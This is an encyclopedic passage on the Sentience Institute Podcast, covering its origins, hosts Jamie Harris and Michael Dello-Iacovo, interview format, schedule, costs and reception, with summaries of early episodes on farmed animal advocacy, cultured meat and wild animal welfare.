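# The Sentience Institute Podcast: its origins, hosts, format and turn from farmed animals to digital minds

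## The Sentience Institute and the launch of its podcast

The Sentience Institute Podcast is a series of 23 long interviews about how societies come to extend moral concern to new groups of beings, and how advocates can help. The Sentience Institute, a small nonprofit think tank in the United States, released the first three interviews on 3 December 2019 and the last on 15 February 2024. Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, hosted the early episodes and mostly interviewed people who work on behalf of farmed animals. Michael Dello-Iacovo took over in 2022 and interviewed academics, mainly about artificial intelligence and whether machines could have experiences that matter morally.

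In the show's public listing, Sentience Institute (2019) promised conversations about the most effective strategies to "expand humanity's moral circle". That is also the institute's purpose, so to understand the podcast it helps to know where the organisation came from and what it meant by the phrase.

### A think tank for the moral circle

Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese founded the institute in June 2017. The two are married, and both later published under the surname Anthis. They came from Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a group in Switzerland and Germany. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Years later, in the Into AI Safety interview *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis*, Reese said that the foundation wanted to spin off Sentience Politics and that the pair took over the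 research side. The rest of the project kept the old name and continued to run political initiatives in the German-speaking area.

In its founding announcement, the Sentience Institute reported a staff of two, with Witwicki as executive director and Reese as research director, and a $60,000 grant from the foundation, meant to cover all its expenses until December. J. Mohorčich, who had a background in political science, joined that October. A fourth person joined in late summer 2018, and the institute reported spending roughly $190,000 that year (Sentience Institute, 2018).

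The Sentience Institute's mission was to gather evidence on how best to expand the moral circle, and to get advocates to use it. The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account for their own sake. The institute's introduction for newcomers gave the example of people enslaved in the transatlantic trade, whom Britain partly brought into its circle in the early 1800s. The image of a circle goes back at least to William Lecky's 1869 history of European morals, and Peter Singer popularised it in *The Expanding Circle* in 1981.

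Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* describes moral consideration as a set of rings, with full consideration at the centre and less and less towards the edge, rather than a single line between insiders and outsiders, which would be too crude. It adds that the real shape has holes and bulges. For instance, Americans treat the bald eagle as a national symbol but give most birds very little thought. Beings given full consideration can still be treated differently, since a hen and a human have different interests.

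The founders wanted every sentient being in the innermost ring. By sentience they meant the capacity for good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering, so a chicken that can feel pain is sentient. In *The Question of Animal Sentience and Consciousness*, Reese distinguished sentience from consciousness, which usually also covers experiences that need not feel good or bad, such as seeing a colour. The institute focused on sentience because most people who have thought hard about the subject regard it as the part of consciousness that matters morally.

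Reese's own view of consciousness was more radical, and the institute did not adopt it. Reese held that nobody can discover whether an insect or a robot is conscious, because the usual definitions are too vague for the question to have an answer. Reese compared it to asking whether there is a mountain in San Francisco. Mount Davidson rises 282 metres, but whether it counts as a mountain depends on a cut-off that people have to choose, which more measurement can't settle. Reese thought this vagueness mattered little for chickens and pigs, since most common theories already count them as conscious. Reese extended the point to artificial beings, arguing that today's moral circle is so restrictive that widening it is progress, even if advocates don't know exactly where it should end. That argument is more persuasive for pigs than for software, because people disagree about whether software can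 be conscious at all.

The institute's stated mission covered machines from the start. In its founding announcement, it called for a society that considers the interests of all sentient beings regardless of sex, race, species, location or "substrate", meaning the material a mind runs on. It made artificial sentience a second focus only in late 2020.

### Why farmed animals came first

The Sentience Institute had a broad mission, a staff of two and no obvious place to begin. A reader of the founding announcement asked why it had dropped Sentience Politics' older questions about the nature of sentience. The founders replied that several leaders in advocacy and effective altruism had advised them to keep the focus narrow. They wanted research questions on which they could make progress and find out fairly soon how they were doing. Expertise would also carry over more easily between projects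 if every project concerned social change. They added that the still narrower focus on animal farming might change within a few years, but moral circle expansion would remain the long-term subject.

Ladak (2021), in *2021 End of Year Summary*, later explained the choice by calling farmed animals an "important, tractable, and neglected" cause. These are effective altruism's usual tests for picking a problem. The cause was important because of the number of animals involved, and Reese, in an interview with Into AI Safety, put the number in the food system at more than 100 billion. As evidence that it was tractable, the founders could point in 2017 to a wave of companies promising to go cage-free and to new products like the Impossible Burger, a plant-based imitation of beef. The cause was neglected because only a small part of the limited money and attention that society gives to animals goes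 to those on farms.

The Sentience Institute also hoped that success for farmed animals would change attitudes to other sentient beings, or at least create momentum for the next expansion of moral concern. This reason had to matter a good deal to an organisation focused on the far future, though the institute presented the effect only as a possibility. If concern for hens does not spread to other beings, the case for starting with hens depends only on the benefit to hens, which is a different argument but may well be sufficient.

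The institute's work on farmed animals placed it in effective animal advocacy, a field that applies effective altruism's methods to choosing strategies for helping animals. A typical question is whether activists should protest inside restaurants and grocery stores. According to the institute's summary of the debate, supporters point to past movements that used confrontation successfully, such as the campaign for gay rights in the US, while opponents reply that such protests make vegans look like a strange fringe and put off recruits. Neither side can run a decisive experiment, so the field has to rely on history, psychology, surveys and the experience of people who have tried different strategies.

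### What the institute published, and for whom

The restaurant example comes from the institute's first publication, a long web page from June 2017 that summarised the evidence on the field's recurring disputes. Each entry lists arguments for each side, followed by considerations that could support either. Before publishing the page, the staff asked for comments from 15 people who had thought hard about these questions. The page reports that a clear majority of researchers leaned the same way on three disputes. They preferred changing institutions, such as laws and company policies, to persuading individuals. They expected welfare reforms to build momentum for more change, whereas critics fear that such reforms lead to complacency. They also favoured arguments about the animals themselves over arguments about health or the environment.

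The page includes a warning not to expect scientific proof, and the last of those three disputes shows why. The Sentience Institute ranked the three kinds of argument on nine criteria, and arguments about animals came first or joint first on seven. But one criterion was whether researchers in the field already agreed, and another was how well an argument fitted the field's own values. Health arguments ranked first on self-interest and mainstream appeal, the two criteria closest to an ordinary shopper's concerns. The ranking is more useful as a record of what a small community believed and why than as a measurement.

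In October 2017 the institute asked a sample of US adults, balanced to match the census, whether they agreed with statements about animal farming, and 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Kelly Anthis (2017) wrote in *What We Can Do in 2018 with Your Support* that the opposition was stronger than the staff had expected, and took this as evidence that advocates should call for changes in the law more often and make bigger demands. Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, though, and people who do so may not vote for a ban or give up meat. The staff mainly wanted a baseline so that they could repeat the questions and see whether opinion changed.

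The institute also published case studies. Mohorčich examined the rise of nuclear power in France for clues to how governments and industries might adopt meat grown from animal cells. One finding was that technical reassurances about a new product's safety can backfire, perhaps because they make the worry look legitimate. Kelly Anthis studied the British antislavery movement and suggested that campaigners against animal farming run a big legislative campaign for something the public can accept, present it as a step towards ending the whole industry, and tell the stories of a few individuals. Anthis acknowledged that both studies mostly confirmed what the staff already thought, and worried a little that such results are less valuable than surprising ones. Later studies covered genetically modified food and biofuels. Harris (2019) added *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement*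 to the series on 26 November 2019, one week before launching the podcast.

This work was meant for a fairly small audience, mainly activists, entrepreneurs, policymakers and researchers in the farmed animal and effective altruism movements. In a 2017 exchange with readers of the Sentience Institute announcement, Reese guessed that the work would mostly influence an even smaller group of organisations eager to change their minds, perhaps only Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities and had once employed Reese. Reese's biggest worry was that important decision-makers would not take proper account of the results.

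In 2018, before it had its own podcast, the Sentience Institute spent 38% of its budget on outreach, largely related to Reese's book *The End of Animal Farming*. Reese gave 27 talks on a tour of Oceania, Asia and Europe and appeared as a guest on other podcasts, including *Our Hen House* and *Main Street Vegan*.

In those appearances the institute did the explaining, but on its own podcast it interviewed advocates. This was useful because much of the field's thinking never reached print. The institute had noted in its summary of the evidence that many of the discussions took place at conferences, in meetings, on social media and by email. The head of a charity who has run a campaign for years knows things about it that appear in no literature review, including why the charity rejected the alternatives. A long recorded interview lets other advocates hear some of this and lets a researcher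 ask for the evidence behind it. The institute never set out this reasoning in quite these terms, but it fits Harris's first guests and the questions they were asked.

### The launch in December 2019

Harris (2019), in *Introducing the Sentience Institute Podcast*, announced the show on 3 December with three episodes at once. All three guests were leaders in effective animal advocacy, and Harris presented the episodes as being about the strategies of their nonprofits:

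- Kevin Schneider, executive director of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court in the US to have animals such as chimpanzees and elephants recognised as legal persons
- Pei Su of ACTAsia, who discussed humane education in China
- Ria Rehberg of Veganuary, who discussed online campaigns as a way of changing institutions

The podcast began as a spoken continuation of the 2017 web page. Veganuary is best known for asking people to try a vegan diet in January, but the title of its episode, as Sentience Institute (2019) listed it, reflects the institute's interest in institutional change: *driving institutional change through online campaigns*. Schneider's organisation tries to persuade judges rather than change people's diets. In the introduction to Sentience Institute's *Kevin Schneider of the Nonhuman Rights Project on using litigation* (2019), Harris pointed out this contrast between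 institutional and individual change, referred listeners to the institute's written summary of the arguments, and said that the interview would discuss them.

Harris welcomed listeners to a show that would interview "advocates, entrepreneurs or researchers" to understand moral circle expansion better, with a focus on farmed animals, and went through a few rules for the interviews. In the written announcement, Harris expected to follow these first guests from nonprofits with social scientists and other academics, business leaders and other experts, but did not mention artificial intelligence.

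The announcement also included a question about what content would be most useful to the podcast's intended audience, the effective altruism, animal advocacy and academic communities. Harris called the early days a process of "learning, iteration, and refinement", and said on the first episode that the team were by no means podcast experts. Two days after the announcement, the Sentience Institute posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. The post shows 22 points from readers' votes and no comments.

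Sentience Institute told donors about the podcast in its *2019 End of Year Summary* (2019), published on 2 December, a day before the launch. The summary divides the year's work into research and outreach, and lists the podcast last under outreach. Its one-sentence entry describes a show on which Harris "discusses advocacy strategy" with activists, entrepreneurs, researchers and others with a stake in the subject. The items above it include two articles in *The Guardian*, advice to four new nonprofits and a cultivated meat startup, and talks in Budapest, Montreal, Berlin and Tel Aviv.

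The research list instead covered a repeat of the 2017 survey, an experiment on whether hearing about animal-free food changes people's attitudes to animal farming, a large review of studies on health behaviour, and a case study of the movement against the death penalty in the US. The Sentience Institute had spent $182,261 so far that year and was trying to raise another $120,000, which it hoped to use to hire researchers.

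## Interview format, release schedule and cost

### Harris's rules for the interviews

Before introducing Kevin Schneider on Sentience Institute's first episode, Harris said the interviews would go "as deep as realistically possible". Harris assumed that listeners already knew a fair amount about effective altruism and animal rights, and wanted to spend the time on material that ordinary members of those communities would not have heard. Harris also planned to say little about the institute's research or the host's own opinions, because the interviews were a chance to learn the guests' views and the institute could publish its own on its website.

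The podcast's models were two established interview shows: EconTalk, which is about economics, and the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Harris ended the episode by thanking people at 80,000 Hours and Animal Justice, a Canadian animal law group with its own podcast, for advice that had saved the team a lot of time.

The show assumes an informed audience, which makes it hard for newcomers to follow. Schneider brought up habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging someone's detention in court, in the first answer but didn't explain what it protects until about 16 minutes later. The assumption also let Harris press for detail. When Schneider said that legal personhood for pigs was not on the horizon, Harris asked how many years might pass between rights for chimpanzees and rights for cows, and whether one would inevitably lead to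 the other. A few minutes later, Harris asked whether Schneider had any more evidence for starting with chimpanzees.

Harris could still raise other people's objections without giving a personal opinion. Near the end of the episode, for example, Harris mentioned that 80,000 Hours had published a rather unenthusiastic profile of legal careers and asked what Schneider thought of it.

This rule relaxed a little after Michael Dello-Iacovo became host. In *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), the guest asks Dello-Iacovo whether he can think of anything sentient but not conscious, and he tentatively suggests insects. In *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI* (2024), Dello-Iacovo interrupts the recording to give a result from the institute's survey, in which about 20% of Americans thought AI systems were already sentient. Both interruptions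 are short, and the guests still do most of the talking.

### From strategy to careers

The web page for the first episode lists 14 topics with their starting times, so it is possible to see how Harris divided up the two hours and 12 minutes. After a three-minute introduction, Harris asks Schneider to sum up how far the Nonhuman Rights Project has got. Most of the next hour is about strategy:

- the organisation's plans for legislation (from 5:05)
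- whether to go to court for farmed animals or for chimpanzees and elephants (13:28)
- how changes in the law affect public opinion, and the reverse (29:00)
- how the organisation chooses states and legal arguments (46:49)
- how suing for personhood compares with enforcing and extending the protections that animals already have (1:00:30)

The longest topic is the organisation's priorities for media coverage, at 19 minutes. Harris spends less time on evidence, with about nine minutes on a forthcoming poll about rights for particular species and another five on what the organisation has learned from past social movements and the risks of relying on such lessons. Those risks applied just as much to the institute's own case studies.

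The last half hour, more than a fifth of the episode, is about hiring and careers, and it shows the influence of 80,000 Hours most clearly. Harris asks whether the organisation is short of money or of good applicants, a standard question in effective altruism because the answer helps people decide whether to donate or to look for a job in the field. Schneider doesn't think either is much of a constraint. Harris then asks how lawyers could help, whether the US has room for another group like this one, how to become a strong candidate for a job there, and which kinds of legal experience are most useful to animal advocates.

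Harris kept to this order in many later episodes. According to the podcast's topic lists, the interview with Elliot Swartz, a scientist who works on cultured meat, turned to the skills of a good researcher just before the two-hour mark and stayed on careers until the end. Frank Baumgartner, a political scientist, spent about the last 20 minutes of his interview on how to influence policy through one's career and on advice for other researchers. The lists also show that in 2021 Harris asked three more guests what was holding their field back and how people could get into it.

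Dello-Iacovo asked Metzinger a similar question in 2022, but the topic lists for the next five episodes have no heading on careers for listeners. Some of those guests explain how they came to their own subject. Kurt Gray, for example, explains in the first minute how he went from geophysics to social psychology, according to Sentience Institute's listing. This is a friendlier opening, but it is less helpful to listeners who want to know what to do next.

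### The page for each episode

The episodes have pages on the institute's website, and the layout hardly changed between 2019 and 2024. Each page opens with a quotation from the guest, followed by a few questions the interview addresses, a short biography, a list of topics, links to further reading, material for discussion groups and a full transcript.

The quotation sometimes combines several remarks. Schneider's draws on about three minutes of conversation, with ellipses and brackets marking the joins, and tidies the wording. It advertises the episode well, but readers need the recording to follow the reasoning.

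The further reading on Schneider's page has separate headings for the Nonhuman Rights Project, the institute, other resources and other podcasts, so listeners could easily find the institute's research even though Harris tried to keep it out of the conversation. Harris suggested using the discussion material to run an event at a local animal advocacy or effective altruism group, which fits the assumption that listeners were already involved in one.

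The transcripts are labeled "Automated, imperfect", and they do contain errors. The first one renders 80,000 Hours as "8,000 hours" and, at one point, farmed animals as "phone animals". It also puts one of Harris's questions under Schneider's name. The transcripts are useful for finding a passage in a two-hour recording, but anyone who wants to quote it should listen to the audio first.

### Length and release schedule

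The podcast has 23 episodes but only 22 guests. Oscar Horta and Tobias Baumann each appear in two consecutive episodes, and Jo Anderson and Saulius Šimčikas share one. According to a listing of the Sentience Institute podcast, the whole series lasts 35 hours and 46 minutes, almost half of it from 2020:

| Year | Episodes | Hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 2020 | 10 | 16.9 |
| 2021 | 4 | 5.9 |
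| 2022 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1.0 |

According to the dates in another Sentience Institute listing, the podcast was monthly at first. Harris released an episode every month from January to August 2020, then one in October and one in December. In 2021 two came out in the winter and two in the summer, the last on 28 July. The next episode, Dello-Iacovo's first, came out just over a year later, on 10 August 2022. Two more followed by early December and another in January 2023. The next episode came out more than five months later, and the one after it more than seven months after that.

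Episodes also became shorter. The 17 that Harris hosted average about 99 minutes, and Dello-Iacovo's six later ones average about 78. Four of those six take around an hour, but the two with Metzinger and Raphaël Millière run to about 110 minutes and raise the average. Only two of Harris's episodes are shorter than 75 minutes. The longest episode, with Swartz, lasts two hours and 21 minutes, and the shortest, the last one, with Schwitzgebel, lasts just under 58 minutes.

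The slowdown in 2021 was deliberate. In *2020 End of Year Summary*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2020) was happy with how people had received the "occasional podcast episodes" but wanted the institute to stay focused on research, and planned to spend less time on the podcast the following year. The institute employed no administrative staff, and Harris was one of its few researchers, so interviews took time away from research.

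Money for more staff was also tight. The institute received 123 applications in its 2020 hiring round and could afford to hire one person. A year later, when it was also studying artificial sentience, Ladak wrote that a lack of funding was still preventing it from hiring researchers it would have been thrilled to have.

By the time the podcast returned, the institute had hired three more people and was using the show for a somewhat different purpose. Sentience Institute (2022) described it as part of an effort to build a field of research on digital minds, which are AI systems that have, or seem to have, mental faculties such as reasoning, agency and sentience. The effort also included a summit at the University of Chicago and regular calls between organisations working on the subject. An occasional interview with a well-known academic could help build the field without a monthly schedule.

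### What it cost

Since the podcast counted as outreach, the institute's outreach spending is a rough upper limit on the show's cost. The totals below come from end-of-year summaries published before each year ended, and the outreach dollar amounts are calculated from the percentages.

| Year | Spending so far that year | Share for outreach | Outreach in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $85,363 | 9% | about $7,700 |
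| 2021 | $109,825 | 5.4% | about $5,900 |
| 2022 | $154,362 | 10% | about $15,400 |
| 2023 | $227,762 | 5% | about $11,400 |

These sums are small, and the podcast received only part of them. In 2020 the institute's outreach also included an opinion piece in the *New York Daily News*, talks to animal advocates in three countries, a presentation to the American Sociological Association, and advice to companies and nonprofits. Even if all $7,700 had gone to the nine episodes Anthis reported by late November, each would have cost about $850. The institute said it needed around $55,000 to hire someone. If that is a year's cost, $850 pays for about four working days, which doesn't seem excessive for finding a guest, preparing detailed questions, recording for an hour and a half and editing the episode.

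Outreach's share of spending nearly doubled in 2022, when the podcast came back. Sentience Institute reported that outreach money that year went mainly on staff time for the podcast and for the call between organisations. By late November Dello-Iacovo had released two episodes and recorded two more, so each cost at most about $3,900. That limit is much higher than in 2020, but it includes the cost of the call. In 2023 outreach's share fell back to 5%, partly because total spending had grown by almost half. Staff time was again the main cost, but the institute also paid for podcast editing.

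Outreach had taken a far larger share in 2018, the year of Reese's book tour. The podcast was a cheaper way to reach people, though the institute had less control over what they heard.

### Reception

No public download figures exist for the podcast, though Rephonic, a podcast database, sells audience estimates to subscribers. Rephonic's free page for the show lists a score of 5.0 out of 5 from 21 ratings, which is weak evidence of quality because people who rate a small podcast usually like it. The page's one written review, by a British listener in the show's early days, praises the depth of the interviews, the variety of the guests and Harris as a host.

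The podcast still has some listeners, long after its last new episode. It appeared briefly in Apple's social sciences charts for Britain, Canada and the US between August 2025 and January 2026. Its best position was 51st in Britain on 5 October 2025, and it fell to 75th the next day. Such sudden moves probably mean that a podcast needs few listeners to enter these charts.

A few people have also used individual interviews. *Thomas Metzinger*, a profile of the philosopher on Sentientism, a website about moral concern for all sentient beings, quotes from the podcast to show how far his own concern extends. Such uses may matter more than chart positions for a show meant to reach researchers and advocates, but they are much harder to count.

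### Since February 2024

In 2026, the interview with Schwitzgebel was still the latest episode on the podcast's hosting page, more than two years after its release. Dello-Iacovo ended it in the usual way, by thanking the guest and inviting listeners to subscribe, and did not suggest that it would be the last.

The institute has also stopped mentioning the podcast in its end-of-year summaries. *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) left it out even though an episode had come out that February. This may not mean much, since the summary was short and listed only research, and Anthis explained that the staff's focus on research had left little time even for fundraising. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) did not mention the podcast either. It covers the institute's surveys of public attitudes to AI and to animal farming, experiments on how people see AI systems, and a study of people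 who use chatbots as companions.

The show's description on Apple Podcasts still introduces Harris as the host and promises an emphasis on farmed animals. The institute hasn't announced an end to the series in the last episode or in either summary, so "inactive" describes it better than "finished".

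## Jamie Harris's episodes, 2019 to 2021: farmed animal advocacy and its widening

Jamie Harris, who hosted the first 17 episodes, also co-founded Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work that benefits animals. This may explain why so many interviews ended with career advice. The 16 guests included a lawyer, an investor, a political scientist and the heads of several charities. Most of them worked on some part of the problem of how advocates should set priorities when they have little money and there are a great many animals to help.

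### Chimpanzees before pigs

Harris's guest on the first episode was Kevin Schneider, executive director of the Nonhuman Rights Project. The group had filed its first lawsuits in December 2013, on behalf of every chimpanzee it could find in New York State. By the time Schneider appeared on the podcast six years later, it had gone to court for four chimpanzees and four elephants. Harris asked him why the group didn't go straight to farmed animals, since there are so many more of them.

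Schneider's answer was partly about the law. The lawsuits rely on habeas corpus, which protects liberty, so the lawyers argue that their clients are autonomous, meaning they can choose how to live. They can support this with a large body of research on chimpanzees and elephants. Schneider mentioned elephants that return every year to the bones of their dead. He thought there wasn't enough research to make the same case for pigs, though he suspected researchers would find more evidence if they looked.

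Schneider also pointed out that most people eat farmed animals, and few want to see themselves as someone who eats persons. Farming states resist even giving hens larger cages. Florida did ban a type of crate for pigs, but he noted that it had no significant pig industry to oppose the ban. He expected new foods to reduce the demand for meat drastically before anyone could make a serious case for the rights of cows. Schneider therefore saw the numbers Harris raised as a reason to wait, because the size of the industry makes such a case harder to win. This is a good answer to which lawsuit to file, but it doesn't settle whether someone who wants to help as many animals as possible should fund lawsuits at all.

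Harris then raised an objection from Maneesha Deckha, a law professor, who had written that personhood campaigns favour the few animals that are "honorary humans". Schneider replied that a legal person need not be human, since corporations, churches and cities all count. His organisation argues that autonomy is enough for rights but not that rights require it, and a legislature can grant rights on any grounds it likes. Harris wasn't fully satisfied, and asked whether freeing an elephant because of strong evidence about elephants might make it harder to argue for animals without such evidence. Schneider accepted that there was some risk, but thought that the weight of evidence in these cases also eased fears of a slippery slope.

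One of Harris's biggest worries was a backlash like the one that followed *Furman v. Georgia*. After the US Supreme Court halted the death penalty in that 1972 case, public opinion and state legislators turned sharply in favour of capital punishment. Schneider was less concerned, partly because a poll for his organisation had found that a narrow majority of Americans, about 51%, already supported limited rights for great apes, elephants, dolphins and whales.

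The institute was studying the same danger. In 2020 it published case studies of the US movements against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. Anthis summarised them as evidence that focusing narrowly on legal strategies discourages a grassroots movement from growing and leaves the cause more fragile. They also suggested that legislators can change the law without public support, which is more encouraging for Schneider's plans.

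Schneider predicted that within five years some part of the US would recognise the first nonhuman animals as rights holders, through legislation, court cases or both. His organisation's main court cases failed. In June 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that habeas corpus did not apply to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Colorado's supreme court rejected a similar case for five elephants in January 2025, just after the five years ended.

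The clearest success came in September 2023, when the city council of Ojai, California, passed an ordinance recognising elephants' right to bodily liberty. Schneider had described this route in the interview, saying that a city would recognise the rights of one or two species and that its law would become a starting point for state bills. He had expected a public fight with a zoo, but Ojai had no captive elephants, so his prediction came true only in a very weak form.

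### Companies, governments and protest

In a 2020 academic paper on the limits of consumer activism, the institute argued that the farmed animal movement had focused too much on changing individuals. Two guests who ran large campaigns described strategies that roughly fit this argument. One of them, Ria Rehberg, said that Veganuary's vegan pledge was largely a way to get companies to change, and that about 40% of the organization's staff time and resources went to corporate and institutional work, according to Sentience Institute's episode notes.

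The other was Leah Garcés, president of Mercy For Animals, one of the largest farmed animal groups in the world. In Sentience Institute's *Leah Garcés of Mercy For Animals on factory farm investigations* (2020), Harris began with the group's own figures. Its corporate policies potentially affected nearly 80 million animals a year, but farms around the world probably held more than 100 billion vertebrates. Harris asked how the group would get from affecting millions of animals to ending factory farming.

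Garcés described a two-part plan. The group would end the use of cages and crates and reduce suffering at slaughter, which would also make animal products more expensive and so reduce demand. Meanwhile, it would help build a market for plant-based food that could eventually replace those products. The group spent most of its money on changing laws and company policies and on organising volunteers. Undercover investigations, its best-known work, were meant to put pressure on institutions. For example, after the group filmed hens that laid eggs for McDonald's and joined a coalition campaign, the company adopted a cage-free policy.

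Harris noticed the resemblance to Rehberg's account. The agreement is encouraging for the institute's position but is not independent confirmation, because Harris chose guests from a small movement in which these ideas were already popular.

Garcés and Harris disagreed more about where to work. Mercy For Animals was preparing an index to help it choose countries in Asia, and gave most weight to tractability, meaning the chance of making progress. Harris, who had commented on a draft, worried that this was too much weight. Garcés replied that the group might already have wasted effort and goodwill in countries where its usual methods couldn't work. Her hardest case was China. It raises about half of the world's pigs, but advocates had made very little progress there. She made a similar argument about insects. In the group's tests, supporters responded best to pigs, then cows, chickens and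 fish, and she expected them to respond poorly to insects.

The two guests who specialised in Asia suggested why progress there might be slow and what it might require. Pei Su of ACTAsia said that most people in China don't understand animal welfare issues, and that reducing meat consumption was among the hardest goals. Jayasimha Nuggehalli argued that Asia most needed capacity building, led by people who live there and speak the language, and that many global policies were worth little without it. An index based on an international group's present methods could easily undervalue such capacity building, although Garcés said that users would be able to score countries separately for grassroots work.

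Opinions differed more clearly on protest. In *Laila Kassam of Animal Think Tank on popular protest movements* (2020), Kassam, a co-founder of the group, discussed Animal Rebellion, a British group that began in 2019 and campaigns for a plant-based food system. Its activists try to get arrested to create drama and win sympathy. Kassam compared them with Otpor, the Serbian student movement, whose members came to take pride in being arrested even though the police beat them. Harris said in the introduction that Animal Think Tank, like Sentience Institute, studied past social movements but had reached slightly different conclusions. Such research is limited because history offers so many movements, and so many reasons why each one succeeded or failed, that careful people can draw different lessons from it.

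The political scientist Frank Baumgartner offered a theory of when any of these methods might work. He is known for the idea of punctuated equilibrium, in which government policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes radically. In Sentience Institute's *Frank Baumgartner of UNC-Chapel Hill on policy dynamics, lobbying, and issue framing* (2020), he said that radical changes can happen when people recognise a crisis or when those in charge of a policy lose their credibility. If he is right, a campaign may show almost no results for years and still be well placed when the change comes, but until then it looks the same as a campaign that is failing.

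### The price of cultured meat

Schneider's hopes for farmed animals depended on better meat substitutes. In the first half of 2020, Harris interviewed three people who were trying to produce, finance or improve them. Christie Lagally of Rebellyous Foods estimated that companies made about 75% of plant-based products on standard meat-processing equipment, so Rebellyous was designing its own machines to cut costs. Lisa Feria of the investment firm Stray Dog Capital wanted more entrepreneurs to develop seafood substitutes, which few companies had tried to make.

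The most technical interview was with Elliot Swartz, a scientist at the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. Sentience Institute's *Elliot Swartz of the Good Food Institute* (2020) is mainly about cultured meat. In June 2020, Swartz thought the most pressing obstacle was the cost of the culture medium, the liquid in which the animal cells grow.

The medium consists of ordinary nutrients, such as salts, amino acids and vitamins, and recombinant proteins, which manufacturers make using engineered cells or microbes. These proteins, which include insulin and growth factors, signal the animal cells to multiply or to turn into muscle or fat. Swartz said they made up 90 to 95% of the medium's cost, or more. Manufacturers sold them in small amounts and at very high purity to the drug industry, which paid well. A food company could accept lower purity and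 make the proteins in bulk, as the food industry already does with enzymes. Scientists could also redesign them to last longer or work in smaller doses.

Harris wondered why nobody had done it if it was so simple. He also quoted a 2014 estimate by academic researchers that the lowest possible price for an animal-free medium was €1 per litre. Even at that price, a kilogram of meat would need about €8 worth of medium, too much to compete with conventional meat.

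Swartz replied that, according to a colleague's analysis, existing technology could bring the price below 50 cents per litre. A laboratory at Northwestern University had also made three growth factors itself and cut the cost of one common medium by 97%, to about $11 per litre. He thought companies might be paying less than $5 within a couple of years and eventually close to $1.

The Northwestern result is good evidence that the price could fall a long way, but reaching $1 from $11 would take a further elevenfold reduction. The colleague's scenarios ranged from $376.80 per litre to $0.24, depending on the assumptions. Swartz admitted that some people in the field remained pessimistic, and said that he had been one of them. He expected factories to take longer than cheap medium. Companies were only just planning pilot plants of 50 to 1,000 litres, and nobody had grown animal cells on the scale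 the industry would need. In a later interview on the *Protein Production Technology Podcast*, Swartz said that amino acids cost much less than earlier models had assumed and that slow regulatory approval remained a main bottleneck.

In an experiment the institute published in 2020, telling people about plant-based and cultured meat reduced their opposition to animal farming, with certain other factors held equal. Anthis thought advocates should be careful in how they promote the new foods, but not that they should stop. The finding complicates Schneider's sequence, in which technology reduces demand and the law follows. Cheaper substitutes could still reduce the number of animals on farms, but people who expect technology to solve the problem may feel less need for a law.

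### Psychology, research and small grants

Harris also invited people who supply the movement with evidence and money. Kristof Dhont, a psychologist at the University of Kent, explained that positive contact with members of another group reduces prejudice against them. The effect is stronger among people who favour hierarchy between groups or hold right-wing authoritarian views, who tend to be more prejudiced already. This appealed to the institute, which wanted to know how concern spreads, though contact with a pig differs from contact between groups of people because pigs can't talk with people or campaign for themselves.

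In February 2021, Jo Anderson of Faunalytics and Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities discussed research for advocates. Anderson's favourite recent project estimated the impact of replacing particular animal products, which helps campaigners decide which foods to target. A month earlier, Ajay Dahiya of The Pollination Project, which funds grassroots advocacy, had said that cruelty to animals and racism had a common root in people's sense of disconnection from one another. Dahiya therefore thought that activists needed inner transformation as well as grants.

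### Wild animals

In October 2020 Harris interviewed the philosopher Oscar Horta about the welfare of wild animals. Harris introduced this as a subject that the show had not yet covered but that was as urgent as the work on farmed animals. Horta had co-founded Animal Ethics, one of the few nonprofits that try to improve the lives of individual wild animals rather than preserve species.

In the interview, Horta criticises what he calls the idyllic view of nature, the belief that wild animals generally live good lives. He points to hunger, disease, parasites, injuries and bad weather, but his main argument is about how many animals die young. In a stable population, each pair of parents has on average two young that survive to replace them. Elephants have few young, and most grow up, but some animals lay a million eggs, and nearly all of their young die soon after coming into existence. An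 animal that starves in its first days has felt pain and had very little time for anything good. Because animals like this far outnumber elephants, suffering in nature may well outweigh happiness.

Horta accepted that this was partly speculative, since nobody has direct access to an animal's experiences. Harris asked whether wild animals had a measure like the disability-adjusted life year, which health researchers use to compare the harm from different diseases, and Horta knew of none. The argument also depends on when a developing animal becomes sentient. An egg that dies before then has not suffered, so a count of dead young could greatly overstate the harm. Even so, Horta's reasoning undermines the comfortable picture people get from thinking mainly of elephants and zebras.

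A more practical objection is that nobody can do much about it. Horta answered with the example of vaccination, which has eliminated rabies from large parts of Europe and North America since the 1970s. The authorities vaccinated wild animals mainly to protect people and domesticated animals, but they also spared many wild animals a painful death. This shows that people can help on a large scale. The later effects are less clear, because more animals survive to compete for food and have young. According to Sentience Institute's topic list for the episode, Harris went on to ask whether such indirect effects make the area less promising.

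Horta returned in December to talk about what to do. In Sentience Institute's *Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela* (2020), he called for a new field, welfare biology, to study everything that affects animals' wellbeing, especially outside human control. Much of the information already exists in ecology, but ecologists collected it for other purposes. For example, Animal Ethics had reviewed wildfire research to find out what fires do to the animals caught in them.

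Horta also wanted advocates to talk less about particular groups of animals and more about speciesism, which he defined as unjustified consideration or treatment of those who don't belong to a certain species. Harris found the idea abstract and wondered what people would do differently. Horta was more interested in changing attitudes over the long term than in reducing next year's number of farmed animals. He said audiences at his lectures usually accepted the arguments against speciesism and began to object only when he turned to the exploitation of animals, though he acknowledged this was anecdotal. The pattern could mean that accepting the principle prepares people for the practical conclusion, or just that people readily agree with a principle when they don't have to change what they do.

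### Beings that may never exist

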